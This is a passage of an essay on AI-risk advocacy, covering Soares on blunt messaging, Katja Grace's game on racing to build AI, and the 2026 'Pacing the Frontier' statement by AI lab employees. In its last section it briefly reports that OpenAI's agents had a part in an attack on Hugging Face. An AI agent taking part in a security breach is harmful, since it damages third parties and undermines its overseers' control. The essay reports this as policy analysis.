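Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and that the governor vetoed. A friend of his who helped draft it thought it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had asked for less. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Politicians were attacking the bill as a burden on a normal young industry, which he took to mean that they had never understood it was about extinction. He thought they could hardly be expected to, because nobody who believed that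 everyone was about to die would respond by asking for an annual report.

As Soares admits, the veto fits both theories. But his complaint about the annual reports is unfair to the people who wrote the bill. Someone who believes that AI may kill everybody can still ask for a modest law because they think no stronger one has a chance of passing.

His better evidence is the reception of the book, which is bluntly worded. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The response surprised his friend too, though the friend pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

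Soares mentions in passing that most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book, so his evidence that bluntness works comes mainly from people who don't build AI. A researcher who agrees that her technology company is dangerous may have to reconsider her career, whereas a general can agree without losing anything. Soares could therefore be right about the people he asked, and Gates and Burns could be right about the people they asked.

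He separates what a person says from how she says it, and accepts that seeming arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. That distinction would have helped in 2010. A critic can tell a researcher plainly that his project might kill everyone without also accusing him of committing the Holocaust.

### Would researchers feel betrayed?

Other people feared that even a polite campaign to slow AI down would turn researchers against safety advocates. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, predicted that AI researchers would come to see the advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Scott Alexander had listed a related worry, that if advocates criticize people who work on AI, the friendly and careful developers will hold back and reckless ones will reach AGI first.

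Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, objects in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) mainly to the idea that asking researchers for caution would betray them. She argues that researchers don't want to destroy the world and many of them agree that the risk is serious, so being careful is in their interest too. She adds that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world, so campaigners wouldn't violate such a right by objecting. If researchers might retaliate, she writes, people should describe that concern as "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect".

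She adds that describing caution as betrayal can make it feel like betrayal. If a man refers to every evening with his friends as "cheating on my partner", his partner may well be hurt, though he has done nothing wrong.

Grace is right about the morality, but Byrnes was making a prediction about how people would react, and people do sometimes resent advice that is good for them. Her more practical answer is that safety researchers aren't the only people who can ask for a slowdown. If they want to stay on good terms with the companies, somebody else can do the campaigning. She thinks the public would be receptive, having discussed AI risk without trouble with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist. (People who are driving you somewhere may be unusually willing to agree.)

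### When persuasion changes what developers do

A developer who accepts the warning may still keep building if she thinks her rivals will. Grace uses a simple game to show when this makes sense. Two players each decide whether to build AI, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance $d$ of a catastrophe in which everybody loses 10 units.

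Suppose that your rival holds back. Holding back too gives you 0, while building gives you on average

$$-1 + 10(1-d) - 10d = 9 - 20d$$

which is worth having only if $d$ is below 45%. If your rival builds, you lose 10 by holding back, since either the rival takes your 10 units or the catastrophe does. Building then costs you $1 + 10d$ on average, which is less as long as $d$ is below 90%. Grace works through the case of a 50% risk, and the same sums give the rest:

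| Chance that building AI causes catastrophe | Your best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever your rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Do whatever your rival does |
| Above 90% | Never build |

These numbers are invented, and losing everything is surely worse than losing 10 units. If a catastrophe means losing 1,000 units, the 45% limit drops to about 1%, while the 90% limit doesn't change. A developer who puts the risk at 5% or 10% would then want to do whatever her rival does, whether that is building or holding back.

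The game leaves out a lot, including the possibility that a second builder adds to the danger. But it suggests that a warning doesn't have to persuade developers that doom is nearly certain. If they already believe the risk is substantial, learning that their rivals believe it too may be more useful.

### The founders who took the warnings seriously

The AI safety movement wanted less work on building more capable AI, but Grace also remarks that many people from the movement have gone into that work, and some run companies that do it.

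In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider it, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for this. But DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. OpenAI's founders presented it as safer than leaving AGI to a company like Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety.

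If you tell an ambitious person that the first AGI will decide the fate of the world, she may conclude that she should build it herself. Yudkowsky reasoned in a similar way when he helped start the Institute.

None of this proves that the warnings sped up AGI development. People with many other motives developed better chips and the methods behind today's language models, and ChatGPT would have drawn investors' attention even if they had never read Yudkowsky. The claim is most plausible for DeepMind, which needed money when funding AGI was unfashionable.

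The newer message is less likely to make people race to build superintelligence, because there is no point in being first if whoever builds it dies along with everyone else. But this argument deters only people who believe it. A founder who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, and that her own team would reduce it to 5%, could still take the warning as a reason to hurry.

### Threats

Grace noticed that talk of slowing AI down makes people think of sabotage or terrorism. She had in mind more mundane measures, such as persuading companies to agree on when they would pause.

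In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an alleged threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it had expelled him and told the police it feared for the safety of people at AI companies. It disavowed his actions and said it was committed to nonviolence.

We can infer very little from one man's alleged behaviour about whether a warning is true, or about the thousands of people who heard it and wrote to their representatives. But an advocate who says that particular people are about to kill everyone should expect a few listeners to think violence is justified. Violence would be wrong, and it would also fail, because companies can replace injured employees and would have good reason to stop talking to their critics. Safety groups can reduce the danger by saying this clearly and by reporting members who worry them,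 as Stop AI said it had done.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace this work.

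SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next afternoon. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

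This is a long way from 2010, when one AGI researcher was fending off strangers in his blog comments. But the signatories were still a small share of the companies' staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count that compares signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
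|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 1.9% |

People who had not signed within a day or two may have agreed, disagreed or been away. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, the company that already talked most about the danger.

The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction. Soares went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% to 20% chance or a 90% chance of killing everyone, the authorities would close it at once. He added that the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by saying the bridge could greatly improve commutes. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

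Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organizers many signatures. He defended the statement's restraint as deliberate. Because the signatories asked only for preparations, people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down or disagreed about how bad the outcome might be.

The comments that 70 of the signatories left support him. They appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the public list. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that careless attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors carried on. Neither sounds like someone who would have signed a call to stop. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination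 to pace automated research* also points out that the signatories disagree with one another.

The statement was cautious, but some signatories were blunter in their own comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic noted that the industry is trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. These comments were about as strong as Soares could have wanted. The organizers got a broad group to agree on a modest request and gave signatories who wanted to go further a place to say so.

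Several signatories hoped that the list would make cooperation easier, much as Grace's game suggests. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that all the others want to slow down. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish this common knowledge. The list can do little to establish it with China, though, because almost all the companies on it are American.

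### What changed their minds?

The attack on Hugging Face seems the obvious explanation, because OpenAI had revealed its agents' part in it only a week earlier. Axios reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Mowshowitz says it made him more open to slowing AI down immediately.

Yet only one of the 70 comments mentions Hugging Face. At least a dozen are about how quickly AI is advancing, and the speed surprised several of their writers. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, said he used to write his own code with some help from Claude, but now only gives Claude instructions.

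The comments may exaggerate the importance of speed, since signers tend to write about the subject of the statement, which was speed. An OpenAI employee might also avoid mentioning the company's worst embarrassment under her own name. But on 4 June, more than a month before the attack, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause and gave the automation of its own work as a reason. Growing capability therefore seems to have mattered to at least one company's leaders before the incident.

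Nobody who left a comment credits Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any other early critic with persuading them, but the warnings may still have had an effect. The list includes Carlsmith, Evan Hubinger and many others who worked on AI safety long before 2026 and needed no incident to convince them. Grace says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other early thinkers persuaded her to worry about AI. Some of the people convinced by the old arguments took jobs at the companies, and were there to sign when their colleagues became frightened for other reasons.

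The warnings may also have shaped how people interpreted what they were seeing. An engineer who watches a model take over her coding could be pleased to have more free time, but she is more likely to be afraid if she has heard that AI might improve itself beyond anyone's control. We can't tell from the comments how many signatories reasoned this way. A proper test would have required asking the same people what they believed before the models became so capable.
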